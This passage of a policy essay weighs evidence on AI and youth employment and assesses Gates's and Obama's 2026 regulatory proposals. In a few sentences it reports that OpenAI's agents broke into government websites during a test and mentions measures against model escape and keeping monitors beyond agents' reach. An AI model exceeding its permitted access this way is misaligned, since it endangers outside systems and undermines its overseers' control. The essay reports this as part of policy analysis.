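The best-known alternative explanation is interest rates. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, and companies that pay more to borrow tend to hire less. Two Google economists, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), raised this objection in *Looking for the Ladder* and warned that blaming AI could lead governments to "overly narrow and inappropriate remedies". Their point about timing is sound, though Google sells AI and has an interest in the public not blaming AI for unemployment. Others blame remote work, which makes beginners harder to train, or the pandemic's damage to young people's education.

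Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested each of these explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in the relevant respect. The table shows their estimates of how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and June 2026.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
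| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 (not statistically significant) |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap. Construction, for instance, is sensitive to interest rates but hardly exposed to AI. In an earlier reply to critics, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the economists accepted that rates affect overall employment but not that they explain the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. The gap also kept growing long after rates had peaked. The test may miss part of what happened in offices, because its measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods.

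Education is a much bigger problem for the study, since controlling for it halves the gap. The economists answer that AI may be hurting graduates' job prospects in particular, because a degree certifies the kind of written-down knowledge that AI can reproduce. If so, controlling for education also removes part of the effect of AI. That is a reasonable answer, but the same numbers also fit the view that the graduate job market is weak for other reasons. The true effect could be anywhere between the two estimates, or smaller if something else is hurting the exposed occupations.

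The timing does not settle the matter either. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic and then fell back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that they have fallen about 30 percentage points since mid-2020, of which 13 only reversed the boom. The other 17 came after November 2022 and took these occupations well below their pre-pandemic level, which a return to normal would not explain. But the Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that with the fullest set of controls, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024, and that something other than AI probably caused the earlier ones. One would expect such a delay if AI had an effect, since few companies could have reorganised their hiring around ChatGPT within weeks of its release. Charts that start in November 2022 therefore overstate AI's role.

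The study may also exaggerate how widespread the pattern is. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was about 13 percentage points in the ADP records but only about 2 in the Census Bureau's national survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap above 20 points. They differ mainly for education, health care and public administration. Part of the difference may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weighted its survey, and ADP's records contain few very small firms. So there is good evidence of a large gap in the office industries, but only weak evidence that it extends to the economy as a whole.

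Other economists looked for the effect in job advertisements. The New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, reported that postings since ChatGPT's release gave "little indication of a distinct AI-driven decline in labor demand". This seems to conflict with the view of Etzioni, who agrees with Gates that AI is harming the young and says the harm comes as "jobs that never get posted". Both could be right if employers in exposed occupations still advertise for experienced people but have cut back on beginners, because a count of all advertisements would partly hide the change.

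In August 2025, the economist Brad DeLong saw no good evidence that AI was to blame for the shortage of entry-level jobs (Fortune, 2025). In June 2026, Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo asked, "Where is the AI jobs crisis?" and still blamed a market in which employers neither hire nor fire much (Fortune, 2026). Anil Gupta, a business professor, answered Gates directly, arguing that neither hiring figures nor entry-level data showed any disruption (University of Maryland's Smith School, *Smith’s Anil Gupta Pushes Back on Bill Gates’ AI Job‑Loss Warnings*, 2026).

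Gupta's claim fits the totals but is too strong for the entry-level figures. Slok's explanation is better, because young people depend on new hiring more than anyone else. But it is not obvious why a general hiring freeze would hit beginners hardest in the occupations where people hand tasks over to AI. AI probably explains some of the gap and a weak market for new graduates some of the rest, but nobody can yet say how much each contributes.

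### The latest figures

Richardson reported in *Canaries Dashboard* that employment in the occupations highly exposed to AI was 0.1 percent higher in July 2026 than a year before, compared with 1.1 percent higher in the least exposed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's October update found that the losses among young workers in exposed occupations were deepening, with faint signs of the same pattern up to age 34.

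The lab's breakdown by sex complicates this. Over the past year, employment of young women in the most exposed fifth of occupations shrank by 5.4 percent, faster than the average of 4.5 percent a year since ChatGPT appeared. But it also shrank in the least exposed fifth, by 3.6 percent, although it has grown there by an average of 1.3 percent a year since ChatGPT appeared. The gap between the two groups was 1.8 points over the past year, compared with an average of 5.8 points since 2022. For young men, it narrowed from 5.2 points to 4.2. The least exposed group is small, so its figures may be erratic. Still, recent losses among young women look more like a general shortage of jobs than an effect of AI.

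Productivity growth is probably too slow for AI to be rapidly taking over work. If companies were replacing many workers with AI while producing as much as before, output per hour should rise quickly. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026) in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* The economist Jason Furman (November 2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

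Gates's fear that the gains will go to a few people has more support. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income (all the income earned from production in the country) in the third quarter, which puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929 (International Business Times, December 2026, *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...*). But this doesn't show that AI is the cause, because the share had been drifting down for decades before ChatGPT, and profits can rise for reasons unrelated to automation.

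### Would new work make up for the losses?

Economists who expect employment to recover usually point to jobs that nobody foresaw. Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller (2024), in *New Frontiers*, found that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940. In August 2025 Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong of Goldman Sachs estimated that wide use of AI would displace 6 to 7 percent of American workers but raise unemployment by only about half a percentage point during the transition, because most of them would find other jobs.

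Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) explained in *Automation and New Tasks* that new technology takes over some tasks, which reduces the need for workers, but also creates tasks that people do better than machines. Employment holds up if the second effect keeps pace with the first. They estimated that it had kept pace for most of the period after the Second World War but had fallen behind since the late 1980s. So the theory behind the optimistic view does not guarantee that employment will hold up.

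Gates would reply that AI can do the new tasks too. This is his strongest point, because no past machine could learn almost any new job as quickly as a person. If he is right about what AI will become, the 60 percent figure is a poor guide, since it describes what happened when only people could fill the new jobs.

His conclusion still doesn't follow as directly as he suggests. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary may still employ one, because an hour of the surgeon's time is worth more in the operating theatre. Similarly, people could keep jobs that AI does better, as long as computing power is scarce and more valuable for other work. But if a robot can do the work for $10 an hour, a person can compete only by accepting about $10. Employment could then stay high while wages fell, and Gates would be right to fear fewer good jobs even without mass unemployment.

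People would also keep some work because customers prefer a person, and because law and custom often require someone to take responsibility. A hospital might keep employing a doctor to sign off on diagnoses long after the doctor had stopped improving them. The price competition Gates describes would gradually reduce this practice in some trades, but it would have less effect in schools, hospitals and government offices, where prices matter less.

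The disagreement is mostly about how quickly AI will take over work, and how much of it. If AI takes over 80 percent of the tasks in most jobs over 30 years, the past is probably a fair guide, since people can move to the remaining 20 percent and much of the adjustment can happen as older workers retire. The past is not a fair guide if AI takes over nearly every task within ten years. Both scenarios are forecasts, and employment figures from 2026 can't show which is right.

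### What would show who is right

Gates's view would gain support if the gap among young workers spread to people in their thirties and forties, and if employers started dismissing staff as well as hiring fewer. It would also gain support if output per hour grew much faster than 2 percent a year while total employment stayed flat or fell, or if the gap now seen in the ADP records appeared in the Census Bureau's national survey. Another sign would be displaced workers staying out of work, or moving into jobs such as home care in large enough numbers to push down pay there.

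The other side's case would be stronger if companies went back to hiring young people in exposed occupations when the general job market improved, even though AI use kept growing. That would be hard to explain if AI were the main cause of the shortage. Their case would also be stronger if national surveys recorded many people in new kinds of work, especially work that beginners could learn in a few months, because Gates expects most new jobs to take years of training. A further fall in labour's share of income would be weak evidence for either side, unless it was steepest in the industries that use AI most.

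It could be a long time before total employment shows whether Gates is right. He expects the biggest change only when AI works almost without errors, so steady employment in 2028 would not contradict him if companies still had to check its output. A fairer test is to look at the first occupations where companies stop checking. Customer service is a good candidate because Gates expects it to be among the first jobs AI replaces. So far, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab has found fewer young workers in those jobs but more in the older age groups. If companies let AI handle most calls unsupervised and still employ as many people in customer service, that would be strong evidence against his argument. If the older workers also lose their jobs and do not find comparable ones, he will have been right about at least one large occupation.

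## What do they want governments to do, and would it work?

Gates wants Congress to pass binding AI laws within months and the world to build a new organisation to oversee AI. Obama also wants binding laws but has said little about what they should contain. Safety evaluations before release look like the most workable of Gates's proposals, because the leading companies already test their models. His proposed rules for open-weight models and for reserving some work for people would be much harder to enforce.

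### Gates's seven steps

Gates called his December letter "a bipartisan AI agenda for the first 100 days". In the order that Stan gives, with details from a paraphrase in The News International, he asks for the following:

1. Members of Congress and their staff should use AI in their own work, for instance to summarise bills and analyse budgets.
2. Congress should pay for trials of AI in public services that could start within 6 to 12 months, and keep human help for people who need it.
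3. One office in the executive branch should direct AI policy across federal agencies.
4. The government should track job losses better, start retraining workers now and change the tax rules to favour employing people.
5. Developers should share safety evaluations before they release their most advanced models, and report serious incidents.
6. Federal standards should govern AI companions (chatbots that act as a friend or partner) when children use them.
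7. The country should strengthen its defences against cyberattacks and biological attacks, and build an AI-based early warning system.

The first two steps make sense even in a letter about danger, because Gates still expects AI to improve public services, and lawmakers who use a technology probably write better rules for it. The risk is that agencies automate decisions and then fail to check them. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a computer system that led it to wrongly accuse tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud. Gates would require agencies to evaluate the trials and keep people available to help, which would make a repeat less likely. Microsoft would be an obvious bidder to replace the government's old software, and Gates still owned a stake in the company in 2023.

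The central office scales back an idea Gates described in August. In that essay, which *Notes on Bill Gates’ AI manifesto* (Alexander, 2026) quotes at length, he recalled what the United States built to fight terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and wrote that AI "will require much, much more" because it affects schools, taxes, elections and energy all at once. A single office could stop agencies from issuing contradictory rules. But it would also give companies one place to lobby, and a president who opposed regulation could appoint a head who did nothing.

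Trump already has a body a little like this. In October he set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Clayton promised to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, a much smaller job than directing policy.

### What Obama has asked for

"Voluntary standards made by a handful of tech companies won't be enough," Obama wrote on 14 September (quoted in Free Press Journal, *Obama Backs AI Safety Laws, Warns Of 'Potential Catastrophe' Without Regulation*). He asked for laws that would address safety, prepare for AI's effects on jobs and children, and spread its benefits widely. He also urged American officials to "take the lead" in setting safety standards for the world, according to a USA Today report excerpted in Welborn's *Hmmm* (2026) on the conservative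 site HotAir.

Obama named no agency, test, tax or penalty, so a lawmaker could not draft a bill from what he said. Spreading the benefits widely might mean higher taxes on AI companies, free AI tutors in schools or a public fund that owns shares in the labs, and each would need a different law. Kamala Harris was more specific. She wanted a federal body to test AI independently.

Obama had some reason to be vague. He no longer holds office, and Republicans could have attacked a detailed plan from him seven weeks before an election, leaving Democratic candidates to defend it. At the fundraiser he told Democrats to write "a very clear plan" themselves and make AI one of their central priorities, according to *Обама закликає демократів мати «чіткий план» захисту штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of a New York Times report. Welborn was suspicious of the motive and commented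 that AI was just the sort of thing Democrats would want to control.

Obama's most concrete step has been to back Project Blueprint, an effort led by Jay Carney to bring AI leaders and Democratic lawmakers together. Сизов adds that Obama has offered himself to AI executives as a sounding board and has talked with both Amodei and Altman. This is in tension with his view that the industry should not make these choices alone. Lawmakers need to hear from the people who build the models, but through a project that a technology investor announced, they might hear much less from the people who would lose their jobs.

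Project Blueprint also has a practical weakness in that it involves only one party. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so a plan that only Democrats like cannot become law while Trump opposes it. Gates addressed both parties and seems to have understood this better.

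### Can the companies police themselves?

On his podcast in September, Ezra Klein put to Gates the opposing view that companies will keep AI safe out of self-interest, because anyone their products harm can sue them. Klein called this the governing view in Washington and attributed it to Trump, to Trump's adviser David Sacks and, "to a degree" in Constantin's paraphrase, to Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia.

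That same day, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on AI safety. It commits the companies to internal controls, oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Huang said that safety "is how trust is earned" and that trust and innovation "are not in conflict".

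Huang's remark is closest to the argument Klein described, though none of the three mentions lawsuits in these quotations. Trump usually cites competition with China. Asked in September whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, he said that "whoever wins AI wins" and that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to Fortune.

There is a stronger case for self-policing than those slogans suggest. A company knows its models far better than an official does and can change its safeguards in a day, while a regulation may take years. It also has a lot to lose. In late September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and then decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, though no law required either.

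Gates told Klein he could hardly believe the question. "You can't rely on the industry to self-regulate here," he said. He pointed out that drugs, aircraft and cars all have to meet safety rules, even though people can also sue their makers.

He could have added that lawsuits deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a court awards $10 million for each death, which is close to the value US agencies put on a life when they assess safety rules. OpenAI was reportedly seeking investment in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Damages for 140,000 deaths would equal the company's entire value. An epidemic that killed 140 million people would cost the owners no more than that, so the threat of lawsuits gives them no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster. Compulsory insurance would not solve this, because no insurer could pay such a claim either.

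Lawsuits also come after the harm, and they require proof of who caused it. If a terrorist had used three AI models and a library, the victims' families would struggle to show which one had enabled the attack.

OpenAI's conduct supports both sides. It stopped voluntarily, but only after its agents had got into government websites. The New York Times reported that executives had earlier dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of testing so that releases could stay on schedule. Self-interest seems to work reasonably well after an embarrassing incident, but that is too late for a danger whose first incident could be an epidemic.

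Gates's comparison with aircraft also has a weakness. American regulators let Boeing's employees do much of the certification of the 737 Max, and 346 people died when two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019. A regulator that depends on a company for its expertise may approve whatever the company proposes. Flying is still very safe, so the crashes are a reason to give an AI regulator its own experts, as Gates wants, rather than a reason to have no regulator.

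The headline of Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) quotes critics of the accord describing self-policing. Amodei, who signed the accord, told reporters it was only "a start". On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on the first deadlines, including one at the end of the month for hiring outside auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). That is progress, although a company that misses the deadline breaks no law.

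### Testing models before release

Gates wants developers to share evaluations that cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Fried (2026) writes in *Bill Gates urges new Congress to pass sweeping AI regulations* that federal regulators would also have the power to enforce restrictions. Sharing the results would take developers little extra work, since OpenAI and Anthropic already publish some of theirs, but deciding when the government may block a model is harder.

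Under a bill that Anthropic drafted in October, independent evaluators would examine the most advanced models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The Commerce Department could then ask a federal court to block a model, but only if it created "a foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, through a bioweapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer. Gates has endorsed an essay by Amodei, but no one has reported that he endorsed this draft.

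The threshold of fifty casualties is low compared with Gates's hundreds of millions of deaths, but it would be hard to show that a danger is "imminent". Anthropic itself judged only "with some uncertainty" that its model Mythos 5.1 could help people make known biological or chemical weapons. A judge might well decide that such an uncertain danger is not imminent, and regulators could then rarely use their power to block a model. Safety advocates said the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House, and Anthropic replied that it would reconsider the thresholds. With looser thresholds, however, regulators would sometimes hold back a harmless model that could have helped doctors or programmers.

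The US government already has a rough way of stopping a model's release. ABC News reported that an executive order in June asked companies to let the government evaluate their models before release. Compliance is voluntary, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. A law with published criteria would at least let companies know in advance what they have to prove, and would make it harder for an administration to use the power against a company it dislikes.

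California has gone further than Congress. Its law SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). In September the state set up systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering auditors. Gates's fifth step would extend much of this to the whole country and add stronger enforcement. But Anthropic's draft would override some state laws, including SB 53, and a weak federal law that did so could leave Californians less protected than they are now.

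Checks before release would also have come too late to stop the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, which happened during a test. In October, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing, such as limiting agents' access to networks and keeping monitoring systems out of the agents' reach. Congress could make some of these practices compulsory, which might do more about loss of control than anything in the reported parts of Gates's fifth step.

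### Can anyone control open-weight models?

Gates told Klein that every AI model should have safeguards and monitoring to stop people from using it to shut down economies or kill millions. Open models could stay free and customisable, but people would have to run them on platforms where governments could check that the safeguards were still in place.

To do this, each company that rents out computers could run a program that reads what people ask a model and what it answers. The program would have to run outside the model so that users could not remove it. An inspector could then confirm that it was switched on.

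This is more practical than it sounds for the largest models, which mostly run in data centres because they need many expensive chips. It would do much less about smaller ones. A model that fits on a desktop computer needs no platform, and engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less hardware. A new law also can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

Defenders of open-weight models object more fundamentally that restricting a model to approved platforms removes much of what made it open. Outside researchers can study an open model without asking its maker for permission. A hospital can run one on its own machines to keep patients' records private. Openness also stops a few companies from controlling a technology that everybody depends on. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on technology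 policy, found too little evidence of danger to justify restrictions and recommended that the government keep watching for risks. Monitoring every model would also give governments access to what people ask in private, and some would use it to look for dissidents rather than terrorists.

The 2024 finding was about much weaker models, and the agency left open the possibility of changing its position. The other objections still stand. Gates's December letter partly answers them, because its proposal covers only "sufficiently powerful" models, in Fried's paraphrase. For those models, the proposal is stricter than what he told Klein. It would ban releasing them in any form that lets people remove the safeguards, which with present techniques would probably rule out all open-weight releases.

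A ban in the United States would slow the spread of American models, but it would not bind developers in China, and an attacker could use a Chinese model instead. For biological weapons, a better safeguard would be the compulsory checks on synthetic DNA orders that AI executives requested in June, because they would work the same way whichever model the customer had used.

### An international organisation

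Gates wrote in August that countries would have to build an international body alongside their national ones. He said it would be "unlike any other institution we have ever created" and would need elements of nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the agreements that protect the ozone layer. In the passages that Alexander quotes, Gates doesn't explain how these would fit together, but we can work out what each could contribute.

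Nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium, which are rare and hard to make. The nearest equivalent for AI is the advanced chip, because only a few factories make the best ones and large data centres are hard to hide. Inspectors could count chips fairly easily but would have more trouble finding out what they were used for, since the same chips can recommend films or train a dangerous model.

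Countries agree on minimum aviation standards through a United Nations agency and enforce them at home, and they can refuse to let in planes from a country that falls short. The 1987 ozone treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and its members later set up a fund to help poorer countries stop using ozone-damaging chemicals.

All three systems also show how hard this would be. In 2003 North Korea announced it was leaving the nuclear treaty, and three years later it tested a bomb. The ozone treaty succeeded partly because manufacturers could switch to other chemicals, but a country that gives up advanced AI has nothing to switch to. Any leader who believes that "whoever wins AI wins" has a reason to cheat and will expect others to cheat too.

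Aviation is probably the best of the three models. It doesn't require countries to trust each other completely, and those that join gain access to foreign customers. A company that wanted to sell its AI in Europe, America and Japan would have to meet the common standard, wherever it was based. Such a system would work better against careless companies than against determined governments, because it would not stop a secret military programme or the theft of a model's weights.

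What exists so far is much weaker. In September, 20 governments and the European Union adopted a document titled "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*). Gates also asked for less in December than in his August plan. He wanted progress with other countries, including China, on AI's cyber and biological risks by the time Trump hosts next year's summit of the G7, a group of large rich democracies. That is a sensible place to start, because neither America nor China gains if a terrorist makes a virus. Having America lead on standards, as Obama suggests, would be quicker than building an organisation and might persuade allies, but China is unlikely to adopt rules that America has written.

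### The robot tax

Gates first proposed taxing robots in a February 2017 interview with Quartz. He reasoned that a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work pays income tax and social security contributions, so a robot that does the same work should bring in a similar amount of tax. The money could pay for more people to teach children and look after the elderly, and he did not mind if the tax slowed automation.

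In August 2026 he extended the idea from machines to software, proposing a tax on robotic hardware and on the tokens (fragments of text) that AI models process. The revenue would replace some of the lost income tax and pay for insurance and retraining, and the tax could "slow the rush away from human labor a little". The published accounts of his December letter mention tax rules that favour employment but not a robot tax by name.

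Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, answered the original proposal in a newspaper column in March 2017. He asked why Gates would single out robots, when word processors and airport check-in machines had also replaced workers. He thought a country should enjoy the extra output and use ordinary taxes and benefits to support people who lost their jobs.

An invented example shows where the two disagree. Suppose a packer costs a warehouse $50,000 a year, made up of $40,000 in take-home pay and $10,000 in taxes on her wages. A robot that does the same work costs $45,000. The warehouse saves $5,000 by buying it, but if the packer finds no other work, she loses her income and the government loses $10,000. The warehouse and the government are then $5,000 worse off between them. A $10,000 tax on the robot would prevent this by making the robot more expensive than the packer. If the robot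 cost only $20,000, the warehouse would buy it despite the tax, and the government would keep its revenue.

But if the packer soon finds an equally good job, she pays her taxes there and the government loses nothing. The robot then saves $5,000 a year, and the tax would eliminate that saving. So the argument for a robot tax depends on Gates being right that displaced workers, unlike those in the past, will have nowhere to go.

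Later economic research is more favourable to Gates's idea of taxing robots than Summers was. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) concluded that a government should tax robots only until the workers who are too settled in routine jobs to change occupation have retired. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimated that the United States taxed labour at 25.5 to 33.5 percent, but equipment and software at only about 5 percent after the tax cuts of 2017. An employer can therefore save money by automating even when the machine is no better than the worker.

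Congress could narrow that gap by cutting taxes on wages instead of taxing robots. It would need to replace the revenue, perhaps with a higher tax on profits, but nobody would have to decide what counts as a robot. A tax on tokens would charge a cancer researcher at the same rate as a company replacing its call centre, and firms could avoid it by using computers abroad. Alexander thinks the robot tax is the most likely of Gates's ideas to become law, because the public is anxious and governments need revenue. He may be right, but lower taxes on wages would do more of what Gates wants with fewer side effects.

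### Work reserved for people

In his letter, Gates asked lawmakers to identify kinds of work that "should be reserved for humans" (quoted by Marsano). Teaching is one example, according to Fried. When Gates introduced this Human Reserved idea in August, he listed questions he could not answer: who would decide, by what criteria, how to stop companies from cheating, and what would happen to trade if one country let robots make something and another did not.

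The trade problem is smaller than he suggests if governments mainly reserve personal services for people. Parents need a nursery nearby, so a cheaper automated one abroad does not threaten local ones. The problem would be serious for goods. A country that reserved furniture-making for people would have to keep out cheaper foreign furniture, or its workshops would close.

Evasion would be harder to prevent, because an employer could obey the rule and still cut most of the jobs. A school might keep one qualified teacher to supervise 200 pupils while AI taught them. The law would have to limit the number of pupils per teacher, as many places already do for nurseries, and someone would have to set a similar ratio for each reserved occupation.

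Workers in every threatened occupation would also ask for it to be on the list. And a rule can outlast its justification once people depend on it. In 1949 New Jersey banned drivers from filling their own cars, officially because of the fire risk. The ban preserved some jobs, and the state kept it long after drivers in almost every other state were filling their own cars safely.

The most difficult question is whether reserving jobs for people would give the public a worse service. Gates can reply that in some jobs, part of what people want is contact with a person. A lonely man in a care home, for example, may want company from someone who could have been elsewhere. This argument is persuasive for care, fairly persuasive for teaching small children, and much less persuasive for reading X-rays. It also matters whether a person is available to do the job. Gates has said that AI will make good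 tutoring free, and a village without a qualified teacher would gain nothing from a rule that kept out the AI tutor. He does expect the reserved jobs to differ from place to place, though, and he wants AI to give teachers more time with individual pupils.

In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that forbids employers to rely on AI alone to fire or discipline workers. But he vetoed a bill that would have restricted replacing mental health workers with AI, a restriction close to what Gates has in mind. Newsom signed more than a dozen AI bills the same day, and if he would not accept that one, Congress is unlikely to pass a broader version soon.

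### Children

Both men want the law to protect children, and again Gates is more specific. Obama told Democrats to say, "here's our plan for making sure our kids are not corrupted by this," without suggesting what the plan should be. Gates wants federal standards for AI companions, with reliable age checks and a ban on designs meant to replace human relationships. He prefers such standards to separate lawsuits, according to The News International's paraphrase.

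California already requires some of this. Under a law that Newsom signed in September, companies that run companion chatbots must have procedures for users in crisis, offer parental controls and let outsiders audit their products for child safety. Those duties are fairly easy to check. For example, an inspector can send a chatbot the kind of message a suicidal teenager might write and see how it responds.

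Gates's ban would be harder to apply, because it depends on what a design is meant to do. Few companies would admit that they wanted to replace a child's friends, and a patient homework tutor that remembers a pupil's name might have that effect without anyone intending it. Age checks also burden adults, since a company can't identify children without asking everyone for an identity document or a face scan. In the United States, they are also open to legal challenge on free speech grounds. The Supreme Court upheld compulsory age checks for pornographic sites in 2025, but judges have blocked several state laws that imposed them on social media.

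Congress could avoid some of these problems by banning particular features instead of intentions. For example, it could bar companies from offering a companion that tells a child it will be sad if the child logs off, or one that sends messages in the middle of the night. A regulator could test for both, and companies would know exactly what to remove.

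## Were the statements alarmist or measured?

An alarmist makes people more afraid than the evidence warrants. By that standard, Gates was alarmist when he said on *Meet the Press* that AI could cause a billion deaths, because he didn't say how likely this was. His August essay was mostly careful. Obama was measured both times he spoke in September, though he was vague enough that the charge of evasion is partly fair.

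Some critics of Gates and Obama shared their concern about AI. One conservative accepted the danger but rejected regulation, and one of Gates's harshest critics thought some of his fears were justified. Opinion in the wider debate was similarly mixed, and NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) described that debate as one with many perspectives.

### Exaggerated or partisan?

On 10 September, the day of Obama's fundraiser, reporters asked Trump whether he had concerns about AI. "No, I don't have any," he said, according to Gil, adding that his worry was that America would fail to win the race. Three days later, in Ireland, he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", Fortune reported. The next day he wrote of an "AI Hoax" by Democrats and compared it with global warming, "where everyone was going to die from extreme heat". He did not name Gates or Obama in any of these remarks.

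The charge of partisanship has a reasonable argument behind it. People learn very little from a warning that the speaker would have given whether or not the danger was real. Democrats tend to favour regulating large companies, an election was weeks away, and Obama delivered his warning along with advice on how to campaign. Beege Welborn made the same point on HotAir, remarking that Democrats would naturally want control over AI. So Obama's concern, taken alone, is weak evidence that AI is dangerous.

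But partisanship does not explain where the warnings came from. Researchers and company heads raised the alarm before Obama did, and Elon Musk, one of the executives who backed a slowdown, had spent heavily to elect Trump in 2024. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, was due to join Senator Bernie Sanders at a meeting in September to press for stronger safeguards, Gil reported. The comparison with climate change doesn't support Trump's argument either. Mainstream climate scientists never predicted that heat would kill everyone, and even if they had, their mistake would not be evidence about AI.

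Trump was also less dismissive than the word "hoax" suggests. "We can put guardrails," he said in Ireland, and he accepted that AI needs some regulation, without saying what kind. Two weeks later he hosted the company heads who signed the voluntary safety accord. The Stochastic Parrot's *Gates Says 'a Billion Deaths.' Trump Retires the Word 'AI.'* (2026) reports that Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". That is an odd choice for someone who thinks the fears are invented, since superintelligence is what the most frightened people fear.

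Around the same time, Trump said that Gates had taken back his warning. Of the 27 news items that The Stochastic Parrot compared, only one, from the Russian agency TASS, reported the claim, and it noted that Trump did not explain where he had heard Gates say this. Trump's claim is almost certainly wrong, because Gates called AI more dangerous than cars, planes and drugs in October and warned Congress about large-scale bioterrorism in December.

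Gates answered the "hoax" remark on 21 September without accusing Trump of bad faith. He told CBS News that Trump was "in the place that everybody else is in", where people first assume that AI is like past technologies. This polite explanation may be partly true, but it does not address Trump's main argument, which is about China. Gates came closer to answering that argument on *Meet the Press*, where he urged Congress to pass safety laws rather than concentrate on competing with China (Kornick, 2026, *Bill Gates warns artificial intelligence 'powerful enough' to cause 'a billion deaths'*).

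Other conservatives took the danger more seriously than Trump did. *Bill Gates Says AI Could Cause Billions of Deaths* (Bolt, 2026), an article for the conservative site Townhall, recommended "a competitive, free AI market" as the best defence. The case for this is that attackers will have good AI regardless of the law, so defenders need better AI, and competing companies will produce it fastest. This is fairly convincing for cyberattacks, where a defender can repair software in hours, but much less so for an epidemic, because a vaccine takes months to make and distribute, however good the AI that designed it.

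Some technologists doubt that AI will change the world as quickly as Gates expects. The best-known case for slower change is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in 2025, before Gates made his 2026 statements. They argued that an invention affects society only as fast as people and organisations adopt it, which has usually taken decades. For example, a model may do very well in tests long before a hospital has worked out how to use it safely.

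Gates's evidence on this point comes partly from his own experience. He told Weise that only three advances in computing had stunned him: the graphical screen that led to modern personal computers, which he first saw in 1980; an early demonstration of what became ChatGPT, in 2022; and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, this year. He thought such tools were now "in a meaningful sense better than I am" at programming, the subject he knows best.

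That is a useful judgement from someone qualified to make it, but it shows only what AI can do. His first example even supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because Microsoft's own graphical system took about ten years from 1980 to sell in large numbers. Gates can reply that people don't need new computers to use AI. The sceptics have a strong case that he is too hasty about jobs, but a weaker one about terrorism, because a terrorist group does not have to wait for hospitals and banks to adopt AI.

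### Too mild or too evasive?

Gil criticized Obama from the other direction, writing the day after Obama's post on X that he was "trying to have it both ways" by rejecting both the accelerationists and the doomers. Gil thought other leading Democrats were also asking for government action "while trying to avoid sounding alarmist".

If Gil meant that Obama contradicted himself, the criticism is wrong. A surgeon can consistently tell a patient that an operation may cure her or kill her, and that much depends on how well the hospital prepares. But the patient would also want to know the odds, and Obama gave none. He rejected two extreme positions and left the whole range between them open. If Gil meant that Obama was too vague, Gil has a point, although hardly any politician has been more specific.

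Greg Sargent, a columnist for the New Republic, was unhappy with Democrats for a different reason. Sargent (2026), in *The Real Reason Obama’s Harsh Warning to Dems About AI*, thought that most of them had "more or less the right position" but that their arguments were "way too narrow to dramatize the real stakes". His headline called Obama's warning to his party "harsh", while Gil, in an article published the same day, found Obama evasive, but Gil was writing about a different statement, the post.

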